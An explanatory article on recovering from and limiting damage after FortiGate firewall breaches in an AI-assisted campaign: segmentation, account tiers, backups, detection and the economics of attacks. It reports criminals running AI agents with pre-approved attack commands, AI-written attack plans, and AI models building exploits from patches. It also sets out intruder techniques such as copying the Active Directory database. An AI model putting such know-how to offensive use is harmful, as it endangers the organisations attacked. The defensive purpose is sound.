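Some owners will be locked out of their firewalls. The FBI and the Secret Service warned that attackers had deleted administrators' accounts or changed their passwords, and that recovery might then take more than patches and password resets. A locked-out owner should disconnect the firewall from the internet before trying to regain control, because the attacker may still be able to log in. ITPro adds that a compromised device may need replacing.

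Whether the owner resets the old firewall or buys a new one, the quickest way to get the office working again is to load a saved configuration. That also restores the old passwords, and may restore the intruder's account if the backup was made after the break-in. The owner should load the configuration with the internet cable unplugged, and review the accounts and passwords before reconnecting it.

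## Limiting the damage after a firewall is breached

A stolen VPN password gets an intruder into the network but doesn't usually give them control of it. In the campaign Amazon reported, the attacker still had to find the important machines, obtain an account powerful enough to copy the Active Directory database, and reach the backups. The network's owner can make each of these steps harder.

### Keeping VPN users away from most servers

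When someone logs in to the VPN, the firewall gives their computer an internal address from a pool reserved for VPN users. On a network with no internal divisions, that address can reach every server. According to AWS, the attacker's mapping tool took advantage of this by reading the list of internal networks the VPN offered, sorting them by size, and looking for running services and machines that share files.

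Segmentation limits how much of a network an intruder's tools can find. Suppose a firm has 40 servers, and its remote accounts staff use two of them. If the rules let those staff reach only those two, an intruder who steals one of their passwords has two servers to attack instead of 40. The rules can also limit the type of connection, so that staff can open files on a server but can't start a remote desktop session on it.

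Domain controllers are harder to isolate than backup servers because company laptops have to contact one to log in, while hardly any remote employee needs to connect to a backup server. The owner can still block remote administration of domain controllers from VPN addresses.

The firewall that the intruder has broken into is often the same device that enforces the network's segmentation rules. SentinelOne's *FortiGate Edge Intrusions* (2026) describes two break-ins from around the same period as those Amazon reported, though the security company doesn't think the same attacker was responsible. In the first, the intruder created an administrator account on the firewall and added four rules that allowed traffic between all parts of the network, which removed any segmentation that existed only on that firewall.

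The most important servers therefore need a second barrier, such as a firewall built into each server or a separate internal firewall with different administrator passwords. Rules on the outer firewall are still worth having, because an intruder may not be able to change them. The intruder at the industrial gas company came in through a read-only account, which presumably couldn't have.

Williams quotes Rik Turner, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, who would replace VPNs with "zero-trust network access". This connects each user to particular applications instead of to a network. Strict VPN rules achieve much of the same effect, and a small firm can set them up on the firewall it already owns.

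### Limiting what one account can do

An intruder who has only an ordinary employee's password can't copy the Active Directory database without first getting into a more powerful account. Copying it from a domain controller requires special permissions, which a few administrator groups hold by default, according to guidance the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts.

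Windows may keep an administrator's credentials in memory on any computer the administrator has used, so those computers are good places for an intruder to look. The agencies therefore recommend sorting accounts and machines into tiers. The top tier contains the domain controllers, the backup servers and the accounts that manage them. Top-tier accounts don't log in to ordinary computers, and lower-tier accounts can't manage top-tier machines. For example, if a domain administrator uses a separate everyday account to read email on a laptop, an intruder who takes over that laptop won't find credentials for a domain controller there.

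Tiers help much less if the intruder already has a Domain Administrator's password, as in at least one of Amazon's cases. In the second break-in SentinelOne described, the intruder created an account on the firewall and within ten minutes was logging in from VPN addresses to several servers as the built-in Domain Administrator. If the servers had accepted that account only from a few dedicated workstations, those logins would have failed.

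By default, an ordinary Active Directory account can add up to ten computers to the organisation's domain, which is more than most firms need. In the first intrusion SentinelOne described, the attacker used the firewall's own directory account to add two computers, which had fewer security controls than the company's own machines. Administrators can reduce this limit to zero and add new computers themselves.

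Once an intruder has copied the whole Active Directory database, the agencies consider the domain completely compromised. Systems that still use NTLM, an older Windows login method, accept a password hash in place of the password, so even a long random password no longer protects its owner. The organisation has to reset every password, and has to reset the one behind Active Directory's login tickets twice because Active Directory also stores the previous one.

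### Isolated backups and immutable backups

The attacker wanted the backup servers partly for the powerful credentials stored on them. But backups also affect whether a ransomware victim pays. A firm that can restore last night's copy loses a day's work. A firm whose copies are gone has to pay or rebuild from whatever it can find, so a criminal who destroys the backups before locking the files can expect more victims to pay. (Backups don't help if the criminal threatens to publish stolen files.)

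The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance gives another reason to protect backups. A backup of a domain controller contains the Active Directory database. If a firm leaves such a backup on an ordinary shared drive, an intruder can take the password hashes without accessing the domain controller.

AWS recommended isolating backup servers, which limits who can reach them. It also recommended keeping immutable copies, so that even someone who has reached the server with an administrator's password is limited in what they can do to them.

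Isolating a backup server protects ordinary copies only until an intruder takes over one of the few machines allowed to connect to it. The intruder can then delete everything. If the copies are immutable but anyone can reach the server, an intruder can't delete them but may still read them and steal the server's stored credentials.

Storage systems usually make a backup immutable by giving it an expiry date and blocking all changes by anyone until then. Owners should check whether anyone can get around this. If an administrator can shorten the period, move the clock forward or wipe the underlying disks, so can an intruder with that administrator's password. A small firm can get much of the same protection by alternating between two external disks and always keeping one unplugged in a locked cupboard.

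Isolation also fails if the backup server accepts Active Directory logins, because an intruder who controls the directory can create an account for it. Rishi Kaushal of the security company Entrust told Williams that backups need entirely separate administrator accounts, with their encryption keys kept elsewhere. Separate accounts suit backups better than the agencies' tiers do, because backups have to survive a takeover of the domain, and an intruder who takes over the domain also controls its top-tier accounts. The firm also needs a copy of the keys outside the network, or ransomware could encrypt the keys along with the files.

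Neither measure guarantees that a copy is clean. The intruder in SentinelOne's first case probably got in around late November 2025 and stayed unnoticed until February 2026. If the victim kept copies for 30 days, all of them would date from after the break-in. Its documents would probably be fine, but restoring a full copy of a server could bring back an account or program that the intruder had added. It is safer to restore the documents from a recent copy and rebuild the servers from scratch or from a much older copy. Turner calls the goal "hardened recovery", in which the firm patches the restored systems and removes default passwords so that the same attack doesn't work again.

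### Recognising an intruder by behaviour

Despite Amazon's warning about indicators of compromise, the two internet addresses it published are worth searching for. The search takes minutes, and a login from either address between 11 January and 18 February would be alarming whatever the explanation. But finding nothing proves little, because attackers can easily change addresses. Behaviour is better to watch, because an intruder who needs the password database can't avoid copying it as easily. However, every behaviour on Amazon's list can also be innocent.

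#### Copying the Active Directory database

An intruder's request to copy data from a domain controller creates the same log entry as routine copying between domain controllers, so an alarm has to depend on where the request comes from. The Australian Signals Directorate advises treating any request that doesn't come from a domain controller as suspicious, but warns that skilled attackers may make theirs look as if it did.

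The rule also flags some of Microsoft's own software. Many firms run a Microsoft program that copies their accounts to its cloud service, often from a server that isn't a domain controller. In *AD Connect MSOL_ User + Suspected DCSync Attack*, a thread on Microsoft's forum, a customer reported that this program had triggered the alert. EliOfek (2019), a Microsoft employee, confirmed the problem and advised excluding the account or the machine from the alert. Detection.FYI's *Potential Credential Access via DCSync* describes a detection rule that excludes these accounts. An intruder who takes over an excluded account can copy the database without triggering the rule.

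It would be safer for the owner to ignore requests from the synchronisation account only when they come from the server where the program runs. Detection.FYI's *FirstTime Seen Account Performing DCSync* explains that an investigator can find the source of a request by matching it with the login recorded on the same domain controller. It adds that a few other vendors' products also need to copy directory data, so the owner may need more than one exception.

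At the antivirus company Avast, staff dismissed as a false positive an alert about a request to copy the directory, which came from one of the company's VPN addresses. The address alone should have ruled out routine copying, because a domain controller has no reason to connect through the staff VPN. Staff looked at the alert again on 1 October 2019, a week after noticing other suspicious behaviour, according to the company's statement in Silicon UK's *Avast Confirms “Extremely Sophisticated” Hack*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Avast Thwarts Cyber-spies in Suspected Second CCleaner Attack* reports that the intruder had stolen an employee's credentials and gained domain administrator rights. The intruder got in through an old VPN profile that didn't require a second factor, according to Dark Reading's *Avast Foils Another CCleaner Attack* (2019), which also says the attack never got past its early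 stages.

An alarm for these requests also misses other ways of taking the database. The second intruder SentinelOne described used a standard Windows feature to back up a domain controller, took the database file from the backup, and probably uploaded it within eight minutes. The backup can look like an ordinary job in the logs, and the only clues may be the time of day and the account that started it.

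#### Managing servers from VPN addresses

An administrator working from home may restart a server over the VPN at ten in the evening, and an intruder with the administrator's password would produce nearly the same log entries. If administrators normally work this way, an alarm on this kind of activity will go off constantly and people will ignore it.

The owner can require administrators to connect through a bastion host, or through a VPN account with its own small range of addresses. Any remote desktop session from another VPN address is then immediately suspicious.

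Remote-management programs cause similar confusion because a help desk may use the same ones as an intruder. The second intruder SentinelOne described installed two legitimate programs, Pulseway and MeshAgent, and hid one of them from Windows's list of installed programs. A firm that uses only one such program can treat any other as a warning.

Failed logins from the firewall's own address were another sign of intrusion in SentinelOne's cases. They could also occur if somebody changed the password of the firewall's directory account and forgot to update the firewall. That mistake would produce repeated failures for one account, whereas the first intruder's password spraying produced huge numbers of failures.

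#### New accounts with dull names

The intruders in SentinelOne's cases named their firewall accounts "support" and "ssl-admin". In the January attacks on Fortinet's single sign-on, Arctic Wolf (2026) found malicious logins from an account whose name began with "cloud-init", the name of a common program for setting up cloud servers. Any of these could pass for a contractor's account or part of an installation.

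An account's name is poor evidence of whether it is malicious, because legitimate accounts can have much stranger names than attackers' accounts. For example, the name of the account that Microsoft's synchronisation program uses starts with "MSOL_" and ends in a string of characters. An administrator who deleted it as suspicious would stop the firm's accounts from updating in the cloud. SentinelOne suggests treating any new administrator account as a breach unless a change request explains it. A firm too small for formal change requests could ask its contractor to email before adding an account.

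The activity just before an account appeared may show whether an intruder created it. In a break-in that Rapid7 investigated, someone downloaded the firewall's configuration file and then created several administrator accounts. A scheduled backup also downloads the configuration file, but it doesn't create administrator accounts.

#### Logs and response time

All of this depends on keeping logs. SentinelOne couldn't establish exactly how or when either intruder got in because the firewalls hadn't kept their logs for long enough. It recommends keeping logs for at least 14 days and preferably 60 to 90. One of the intruders entered in late November and became active in February, which suggests keeping them for 90 days or more. The firewall should also send its logs to another system as it writes them, because an intruder with administrator access can delete the local ones. SentinelOne sells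 such systems, but a simple log server would also preserve the evidence.

Defenders also have to respond quickly, because an attacker can go from a new firewall account to a Domain Administrator login in ten minutes. An alert that staff don't read until Monday would come too late. Williams reports that the attacker in Amazon's case had also given an AI coding agent advance permission to run some attack tools without approval for each command, so an intrusion can continue without waiting for its operator to type. Software can disable a suspicious account automatically, but it will sometimes lock out a real employee. That risk is reasonable for an employee's VPN account at three in the morning, but for the account that runs the backups, the owner should probably have the software call a person instead.

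### What the attacker's failures can prove

The attacker's own notes are the best evidence that inner defences work, because they record repeated failures and the attacker had no reason to overstate how well the victims were protected. According to Computing, the flaws that the attacker tried to exploit included two in Veeam's backup software and one in QNAP storage devices, so these failures mostly concern systems behind the firewall.

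| What the notes recorded | Defence that may deserve the credit | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The service already had the patch | Patching of internal systems | The attack failed for some other reason, and the attacker misread it |
| The necessary port was closed | Segmentation, or the server's own firewall | The service wasn't running |
| The flaw didn't affect that version of the operating system | Regular upgrades | The victim happened to run a different version |
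| Key systems were "well-protected", with "no vulnerable exploitation vectors" | Probably patching | A more skilled attacker would have found a way in |

The last entry concerns a confirmed victim, so the attacker had already broken into that organisation before getting stuck. This is good evidence that inner defences can limit the damage after the outer one fails, but weaker evidence of how strong those inner defences were. AWS found that the attacker couldn't adapt an exploit or work out why one had failed, so a modest obstacle may have been enough. The attacker also used AI to write operational reports, so a language model may have written "well-protected" because a scan found nothing.

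The notes, as AWS describes them, don't mention MFA stopping anyone. The claim that it did comes from a later LinkedIn post by CJ Moses, reported by CSO Online. Moses may well have seen login records that Amazon didn't publish. The published facts are consistent with the claim, since the breached firewalls required only a password, but they don't prove it. Suppose the attacker tried 3,000 firewalls and got into 600, none of which had MFA. If half of the other 2,400 had guessable passwords and MFA, then MFA stopped 1,200 break-ins. But the attacker would also have got into only 600 if none of the 2,400 had MFA and their owners had chosen better passwords.

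Nobody can tell from this campaign whether MFA, segmentation or patching stopped more attacks, because Amazon hasn't published how many firewalls the attacker tried, which defences each one had, or where each attempt failed.

The Cyber and Ramen analysis reports 2,516 targets in the attacker's log but not how many attempts succeeded. Dividing Amazon's 600 firewalls by that number gives about 24%, but this isn't a success rate if CyberInsider is right that the attacker already had a configuration for each target. In that case, the log lists attempts to get further with stolen data, while Amazon's figure counts firewalls that the attacker broke into in the first place. The published accounts also don't say how many of the VPN attempts worked.

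SentinelOne's two cases offer some separate evidence that detection can limit the damage. In the first, the intruder's network scan set off alerts, and defenders stopped the intrusion before it spread further. SentinelOne says defenders stopped the second at the same stage, but by then the intruder had taken the Active Directory database. SentinelOne saw no sign that the intruder used the stolen passwords before the defenders regained control. The defenders may therefore have prevented ransomware, but they still had to treat every password in the organisation as stolen.

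## Why neglected basics cost more when attackers use AI

Many organisations have run firewalls with weak passwords for years without a serious break-in. Some were lucky, but others probably escaped because a skilled attacker would have needed more hours to break into their networks and make money there than the result was worth. If AI does much of that work for a few dollars, these organisations lose that protection even though their own security has not changed.

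### When an attack is worth making

A criminal who wants money has a reason to attack a target only if the expected gain, pV, exceeds the cost of the attempt, c. Here p is the chance that the attempt succeeds, and V is what a success is worth to the attacker.

Much of the cost of an intrusion is skilled labour. AI replaces some of this labour and so lowers c. If a target's pV was below the old cost but is above the new one, attackers now have a reason to try it. The owner can remove that reason by reducing p or raising c until the attack loses money again.

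Suppose an attempt on a small firm has a 2% chance of success, and a success is worth $5,000 to the attacker. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Situation | p | Expected gain (pV) | Cost (c) | Result for the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled labour, password only | 2% | $100 | $150 | Loses $50 |
| AI does most of the work, password only | 2% | $100 | $20 | Gains $80 |
| AI does most of the work, MFA on every account | 0.02% | $1 | $20 | Loses $19 |

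The firm's security is the same in the first two rows. The last row assumes a hundredfold effect from MFA, which is optimistic, but the result doesn't depend on it. Meyer and colleagues found that MFA stopped 98.6% of attacks on accounts with leaked passwords. At that rate, the expected gain would be $1.40.

Other basic defences fit the formula too. Taking the management interface off the internet mainly lowers p, segmentation raises c, and good backups lower V.

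The formula leaves out attackers who want secrets or revenge. It also assumes that attackers know p and V at least roughly. They often don't, which helps explain why so many careless people come to no harm.

### Why many weak targets escaped

Sending ten million phishing emails costs hardly more than sending five million, according to Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley (2010) called such attacks scalable and contrasted them with attacks that take work on each victim. For $2,800, an attacker could reach 350 million people by spam, but only 386 if each took an hour of work at the minimum wage. An attacker who works on victims individually therefore has to pick the few who are worth far more than average.

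Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, tried to explain why bad security habits so rarely lead to disaster. In one survey they cite, 90% of people shared passwords between accounts, yet estimates of how many users had an account hijacked in a year were below 5%. They argue that an attacker who targets a crowd pays for every attempt and can't tell in advance which ones will work. For example, some people use their dog's name as a password, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost more than the hijacked accounts would bring in. People with these passwords are safe because there are too few of them to make the attack profitable.

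Careless firewall owners may have had some of the same protection. Suppose building the tools for a campaign takes $20,000 of work, and each weakly protected firewall brings in $200. If there were 80 such firewalls on the internet, the campaign would earn $16,000 and wouldn't be worth starting. If AI cuts the cost of building the tools to $2,000, eleven weak firewalls are enough to make the campaign profitable.

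This theory needs care when applied to companies, because Florêncio and Herley were writing about consumers and set companies aside. Guessing common firewall passwords is also a scalable attack, and *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) concludes that everyone needs to defend against scalable attacks because they reach everyone. So even by this theory, a firm that kept a guessable password on an exposed login page was taking a bad risk.

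The theory better explains what happened after a correct guess. An attacker still had to read the configuration file, work out which machines mattered and try to get into them, which took time for each victim. A criminal could have a small firm's firewall password for years and never use it because the firm didn't seem worth the hours an attack would take.

Attackers have usually had to choose between a generic attack on millions of people and careful work on one valuable victim. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models make it possible to do both, because a model can read each victim's files and adapt to them.

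Carlini and colleagues tested part of this idea on half a million emails from the energy company Enron. Conventional software for finding sensitive data found slightly more than 300 passwords, and just under 70% of its hits were correct. A language model found more than 600, and over 95% of its hits were correct. The model cost $60 to $100 to run, compared with $1.50 for the conventional software, but they calculated that the model was still the better choice if a password was worth more than 40 cents. Their calculation assumes that removing false hits by hand costs nothing, which favours the conventional software.

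They also point out that criminals can tolerate unreliable tools. If a model's mistakes ruin one attempt in ten, the attacker loses about a tenth of the gain. This fits the campaign Amazon reported. AWS found that the attacker's AI-written code was crude and failed on unusual input, but an attacker with hundreds of other networks to try could accept those failures.

### What an attack costs

Published costs of AI attacks come from tests and are well below what a human expert would charge. *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2025) is the closest to Amazon's case because its test began after the break-in, with an AI system that already had a foothold in a test network running Active Directory. Each account the system fully took over cost $17.47 on average. Companies that carry out such tests with human staff typically charge $100 to $300 an hour.

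The result was less one-sided in a later test, *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), where one version of an AI agent cost $18.21 an hour and another cost $59. American penetration testers, whom organisations hire to attack their own systems, earn an average of $125,034 a year, or about $60 an hour. The more expensive version saved almost nothing on wages, but the cheaper one found about as many flaws as the expensive one did.

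The lowest figure is from July 2026. In *Mako* (2026), an AI system solved 104 web-hacking exercises for $478.99, or about $4.61 each.

An attacker's real costs would be higher than these figures. Every exercise that *Mako* counts as solved had a solution, but most attempts on real targets fail, and the attacker pays for those too. If each attempt cost $4.61 and 2% succeeded, a successful break-in would cost about $230. An attacker also has to pay for servers and spend time on the work. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), an evaluation of AI agents for attack and defence, includes the cost of models and paid lookup services but excludes servers and the time people spend reviewing results.

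An American tester's salary is also a poor guide to what the attack would have cost without AI, because the attacker in Amazon's report was unlikely to hire a team of professionals. Without AI, this person might have run a smaller campaign, bought ready-made tools or committed some other crime.

The invented cost of $20 per attempt is therefore reasonable for the AI alone, but probably low for everything an attempt requires. The result would be the same even if the real cost were several times higher, because an attack with an expected gain of $100 would still be worth making at $90 per attempt.

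### What the owner stands to lose

The owner's expected yearly loss is the number of serious attempts, times the chance that each succeeds, times the cost of a successful one. A serious attempt here means one by an attacker who is ready to continue into the network, so thousands of automated password guesses might count as less than one serious attempt.

Suppose a firm faces one serious attempt every ten years on average, with a 2% chance of success, and a successful attack would cost it $200,000. The expected loss is $400 a year, so on these numbers a defence that costs $1,000 a year isn't worth buying. *The Iterated Weakest Link*, an article on security spending, suggests that it can be rational for a defender to let some attacks succeed.

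If cheap AI raises the number of serious attempts to two a year, the expected loss becomes $8,000. MFA that cuts the chance of success to 0.02% reduces this to $80, so a $1,000 defence now saves $7,920.

Nobody has measured how many serious attempts a typical firm faces, and the rise from 0.1 to 2 is invented. But the firm can decide without an exact number because, with these chances and losses, the defence pays for itself if serious attempts come more often than about once every four years.

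The victim can lose far more than the attacker gains. In these examples, a break-in is worth $5,000 to the attacker, who might sell the access, and costs the victim $200,000 in lost business and repairs. A defence can therefore be a good investment even against criminals who make very little. IT-Online, reporting on a study of breach costs, contrasts attacks that cost thousands of dollars to launch with breaches that cost millions. That difference is a good reason to spend on defence, but it doesn't show that the attacks are profitable, because the criminal doesn't collect what the victim loses.

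Extra layers of defence can offset a very large increase in attempts. In *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, Lohn (2026) modelled an attacker who must get past several defences in a single attempt. If each defence fails one time in ten, two of them let through one attempt in 100 and three let through one in 1,000. A firm that faces ten times as many attempts can therefore return to its old level of risk by adding one more layer.

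Layered defences work only if they fail independently. A firm that reuses a password on the firewall and in Active Directory may think it has three layers when it has two.

Lohn also assumes that the attempts differ. Today's mass attacks mostly repeat one technique, so a defence that stops the first attempt will usually stop the rest. AI could make the attempts more varied as well as more numerous, and then a firm would need the extra layers.

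### What AI added to the campaign

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that AI greatly reduced the attacker's effort. Mass scanning and password guessing were automated long before generative AI. Rik Turner of Omdia told Williams that AI helps with guessing because it can change one digit in a password in a fraction of the time it used to take. This is a poor example, since a simple program could already do that almost instantly.

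The number of firewalls breached, 600, isn't good evidence of AI's effect either. Earlier leaks of Fortinet credentials covered many more devices, and FortiBleed compromised more than 100 times as many as this campaign did, largely with methods that don't need a language model.

The best evidence against a large effect comes from criminals' own conversations. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts and chat messages from the cybercrime underground, spanning more than 15 years. They found that AI coding tools mostly helped people who were already skilled, who used them to check for errors and to write code they would otherwise have copied from elsewhere. Less skilled people got little from these tools that they couldn't get from ready-made scripts. AI had made more difference in areas where automation was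 already common, such as social media bots and some romance scams.

Hughes and colleagues also distrust striking individual cases, especially from security companies, which have a reason to present a small experiment as a major trend. Amazon sells security services and its report describes a striking case, but the evidence comes from the attacker's own files, so it is hard to dismiss as marketing.

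Forum posts are also limited evidence, because someone who has built a profitable system may not want to discuss it, and the study did not cover organised crime groups or states. It is quite possible that most unskilled criminals get little from AI while a persistent one builds a working operation with it. If so, Amazon's case shows that this can happen, but not how often it does.

The clearest gains from AI came after the password guessing. The attacker used AI to write programs that sorted stolen configurations, automated the VPN connections and collected the results on dashboards. AWS thought the number and variety of these tools would normally suggest a well-funded team of developers. The AI also wrote attack plans with estimated success rates and times.

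Williams describes a system called ARXON, which took data from inside a victim's network, passed it to language models, and produced a step-by-step plan for that network. Reading a network and deciding what to do next used to take an attacker time on every victim. ARXON automated some of this work, so an attacker could repeat it across many victims with little extra effort.

AI replaced a skilled intruder's labour only in easy cases. The commands in the AI-generated plans were technically accurate, according to AWS, but the attacker struggled whenever a network differed from what the plan assumed, where a skilled intruder would have adapted.

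Other observers describe the change in similar terms. Nick Harris, chief information security officer of Assured, told Williams that the campaign was "standard automation via custom tooling" and not an AI-generated attack. Rishi Kaushal of Entrust said that the attackers had become faster and cheaper but no smarter. Drawing on its own casework and data from more than 625,000 customers, the security company Sophos (2026) reports that AI helps attackers and defenders carry out familiar operations faster, but that evidence of entirely new types of attack is limited. In the formula's terms, all three describe a fall in c and say little about p.

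How far c fell is unknown. CJ Moses judged from long experience that the campaign would once have needed a larger and more skilled team, but nobody has observed what this attacker would have done without AI.

### Turning access into money

Easier break-ins may not lead to many more profitable crimes if the difficult part comes later, as Herley argues it often does. For example, a stolen bank password is worth less than it seems because banks reverse fraudulent transfers. Thieves have to recruit people to receive the money and send it on in a way the bank can't reverse, and each recruit is useful only once or twice. Hijacked computers in rich countries also sold for little, about $100 to $180 per thousand.

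A company's network is worth much more than a home computer, but somebody still has to choose the victim, lock the files, negotiate the ransom and launder the payment. FortiBleed's known ransomware victims are a tiny fraction of its compromised devices, so even if many cases are unreported, the criminals probably weren't limited by how many devices they could break into.

Competition can also make a break-in worth less. *Small World*, a study of attackers who pursue the same victims, shows that several attackers together always extract less than one would alone. Florêncio and Herley give the example of an account with a very common password. Every criminal who tries the usual list gets in, and they have to share whatever is there. If too much stolen access on the market reduced V from $5,000 to $1,000 in the earlier example, the expected gain would fall to $20, and an attempt that cost $20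 would only break even.

AI will therefore probably increase the number of profitable attacks by less than the fall in c suggests. But it may also make the later stages cheaper. In another of their tests on the Enron emails, Carlini and colleagues had a model describe everyone each employee wrote to, and it correctly identified one man who was having an affair with a colleague. A criminal could use this for blackmail. Only one model did this reliably, and running it on the whole collection would have cost several thousand dollars in 2025, so it wasn't yet a sensible way to make money. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) makes the related argument that ransomware became popular partly because tailoring an attack to each victim cost too much.

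Choosing victims may be a more ordinary and more important use of AI. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) treats a target that the attacker pursues for nothing as a false positive, like a false alarm in a medical test. The later article illustrates how hard these are to avoid. If one target in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one success in 20 attempts, the attacker has to find a visible sign that is 500 times more common among the worthwhile targets than among the rest.

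Cheaper attempts make this much easier. An attacker who can afford to succeed only once in 200 attempts needs a sign that is 50 times more common. The stolen data also helps, because a configuration file that lists dozens of branch offices probably belongs to a company with money. A program can sort thousands of these files, so a medium-sized firm is less likely to escape notice, though a small one still may.

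### When the attacker moves on

The attacker Amazon described usually left well-defended networks alone and looked for easier ones. Moses told CSO Online that attackers "often choose the path of least resistance". This helps firms with good defences, but it suggests that those defences can push an attacker towards other firms.

Florêncio and Herley describe a clear case of this with payment cards. Researchers had found a way to use a stolen European card without knowing its PIN. Criminals had little reason to use this method, because European shops also accepted American cards that didn't need a PIN. The PIN still protected European cardholders, but partly because other stolen cards were easier to use.

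A firm's defences may shift harm to other firms, depending on what limits the attacker. Suppose an attacker has time to target only the 50 weakest of 1,000 firms. If one of those 50 adds MFA, the attacker moves on to the next weakest, and 50 firms are still under attack. A firm can therefore avoid attack by being somewhat more secure than the 50 weakest, even if its own security is poor.

Now suppose AI lets the attacker try all 1,000 firms. Having better defences than average no longer protects a firm, because the attacker will try every firm where pV exceeds c. But a firm that adds MFA now reduces the total harm, because it no longer diverts the attacker to a neighbour that would otherwise have been left alone. If enough firms add MFA, the campaign may become unprofitable, and then even the firms that did nothing benefit.

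The attacker Amazon reported fell between these cases. The scanning could reach every exposed management page, but the work inside networks still took some of the attacker's attention. Firms that resisted therefore probably shifted some of the attacker's effort to other targets, though less than if the attacker had done everything by hand.

Little direct evidence shows how much harm moves in this way. In *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume*, Ransbotham and Mitra studied attempts to exploit 333 software flaws at 960 firms in 2006 and 2007. When somebody published a flaw immediately, attackers tried it on slightly more firms but made about 3.6% fewer attempts. The researchers suggest that attackers were checking many firms quickly and giving up where they found protection. They thought it possible, perhaps likely, that attackers then concentrated on firms without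 a security service, but they had no data on those firms. Nobody has published where the attacker Amazon reported went after giving up on a network.

Owners therefore can't judge whether a firewall is safe enough by comparing it with other firms' firewalls. If an attempt costs $5 and a success is worth $5,000, an attacker makes money on average whenever the chance of success is above 0.1%. A firm that cuts that chance from 2% to 1% may be safer than most other firms, but it is still profitable to attack.

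## How far the basics protect against stronger AI-assisted attackers

Amazon's report suggests that basic security measures stopped this attacker wherever organisations had them in place, which is probably true. But this attacker couldn't repair an exploit (a program or method that takes advantage of a software flaw) when it failed. Whether the same measures will stop AI-assisted attackers in general depends on what happens when the AI can make those repairs.

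Some attackers already have better tools or more skill. Help Net Security's *The exploit gap is closing* (2026) cites Anthropic's November 2025 disclosure that a Chinese state-sponsored group used its coding tool, Claude Code, to run complete attacks against about 30 targets. It also reports that a newer Anthropic model, Claude Mythos, found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and wrote working exploits without human guidance. Between 3 October and 5 November 2026, Amazon's decoy servers received requests from AI agents that criminals were running on ARTEX, an open-source security-testing framework, according to Moses.

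### What changes when the AI can adapt

Better AI helps an attacker most where they can reach software that has a flaw. It doesn't help them guess a random 20-character password or connect to a port that the firewall has closed to outsiders.

If an exploit failed because a server ran a slightly different version of the software from the one the exploit was written for, the attacker in Amazon's report would have moved on. A more capable AI could read the error message, work out the difference and adapt the exploit. Some of the failures in that attacker's notes are therefore weak evidence of how the same networks would fare against a better attacker. A server that was patched or out of the attacker's reach would still be safe from that exploit, but one that merely ran an unusual version might not be.

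Adapting also makes an intruder easier to notice, because every new attempt is another chance to set off an alarm. Suppose an intruder needs 20 actions to get from the firewall to the backups, and each attempt at an action has a 5% chance of triggering an alarm that somebody acts on. If every action works the first time, the intruder has about a 36% chance of finishing undisturbed. If each action takes three attempts, that chance falls to under 5%. A very capable AI might need fewer attempts or choose ones less likely to trigger alarms, and extra attempts add no risk of detection if nobody reads the alarms.

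### How attackers learn from a patch

A patch replaces the flawed part of a program with a corrected one. Anyone with both versions can compare them to see what changed, a technique called patch diffing. If the new version checks who sent a message and the old one didn't, the old version probably accepts forged messages. This puts owners who haven't installed the patch in more danger than they were before its release.

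Turning a patch into a working exploit used to take skilled people a long time. Fortinet now expects attackers with AI to do this in hours or days instead of weeks, according to gHale (2026) in *Fortinet Product Fixes Include AI Security Testing*. The Decoder describes a researcher named Anand who did it in 30 minutes with a language model. Anand had also reported a serious flaw in an online store and learned that ten other people had reported it in the previous six weeks. Anand worried that still others might have found it and kept quiet.

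Fortinet first had AI models attack its own products without access to the source code, as an outsider would. According to Help Net Security's *Fortinet patches critical FortiOS flaws found with AI help*, the models found few exploitable flaws this way, but they were good at comparing versions and building exploits for flaws that Fortinet had already fixed. Most of the new findings came after Fortinet gave the models its source code. In more than 100 tests across 30 product families, about 40% of the findings were real vulnerabilities, 30% were false alarms and the rest were possible improvements.

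An outsider with AI probably finds it much easier to exploit a flaw that Fortinet has just fixed than to discover a new one. This difference helps protect owners who install patches quickly, but leaves others exposed. It may not last, because models are improving and source code sometimes leaks.

### Fortinet's October release

Fortinet released fixes for five products, including FortiOS, on 21 and 22 October 2026. Cybernews' *Fortinet says patch now, details later* reports that this was the first release to include fixes for flaws found in the company's AI-assisted testing. Fortinet rated the flaws critical or high, but withheld the details until 10 November to give customers time to upgrade.

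Fortinet's Carl Windsor told customers who couldn't upgrade immediately to limit administrator access to trusted addresses, use strong and unique credentials, and require MFA. Amazon recommended much the same measures in February. Windsor added that these steps reduce the risk temporarily and are no substitute for upgrading.

Yordan Ganchev of the security company watchTowr criticised the delay, telling Cybernews that three weeks without details would give attackers "a playground to go hunting" and that announcing big vulnerabilities in advance only prompts people to get their patch-comparison tools ready. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, Schneier (2026) quotes a software developer whose AI agents could find an exploit from little more than a rumour of the flaw. Secrecy presumably still hinders less capable attackers, but it offers less protection than it used to.

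It also had a drawback for owners, which became clear on 10 November. Bailey's *CVE-2026-126259* (2026) reports 98 flaws across Fortinet's products, 18 of them critical. Security NEXT's *「FortiOS」に複数の脆弱性* (2026) reports that eight were in FortiOS, three of them critical. One of the three, CVE-2026-126259, affects firewalls that work in a group so that one can take over if another fails. The firewalls send each other messages to stay synchronised, and in some set-ups they didn't check where a message came from. An attacker who sent a forged message could run commands with full administrator rights. Intruder's *CVE-2026-126259* (2026) reports that Fortinet's staff found the flaw with Claude Mythos.

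No password or second factor protects against this flaw, because the attacker never logs in. Restricting the management page probably doesn't either, because the forged messages go to a different service. An owner who can't upgrade can protect the firewalls by keeping the traffic between them on its own isolated ports, or by installing a "virtual patch", a filter that blocks the attack. In October, the Japanese technology site @IT listed virtual patches among Fortinet's interim measures, but most of the others concerned administrator access. Owners could not have known then that they should isolate the link between their firewalls.

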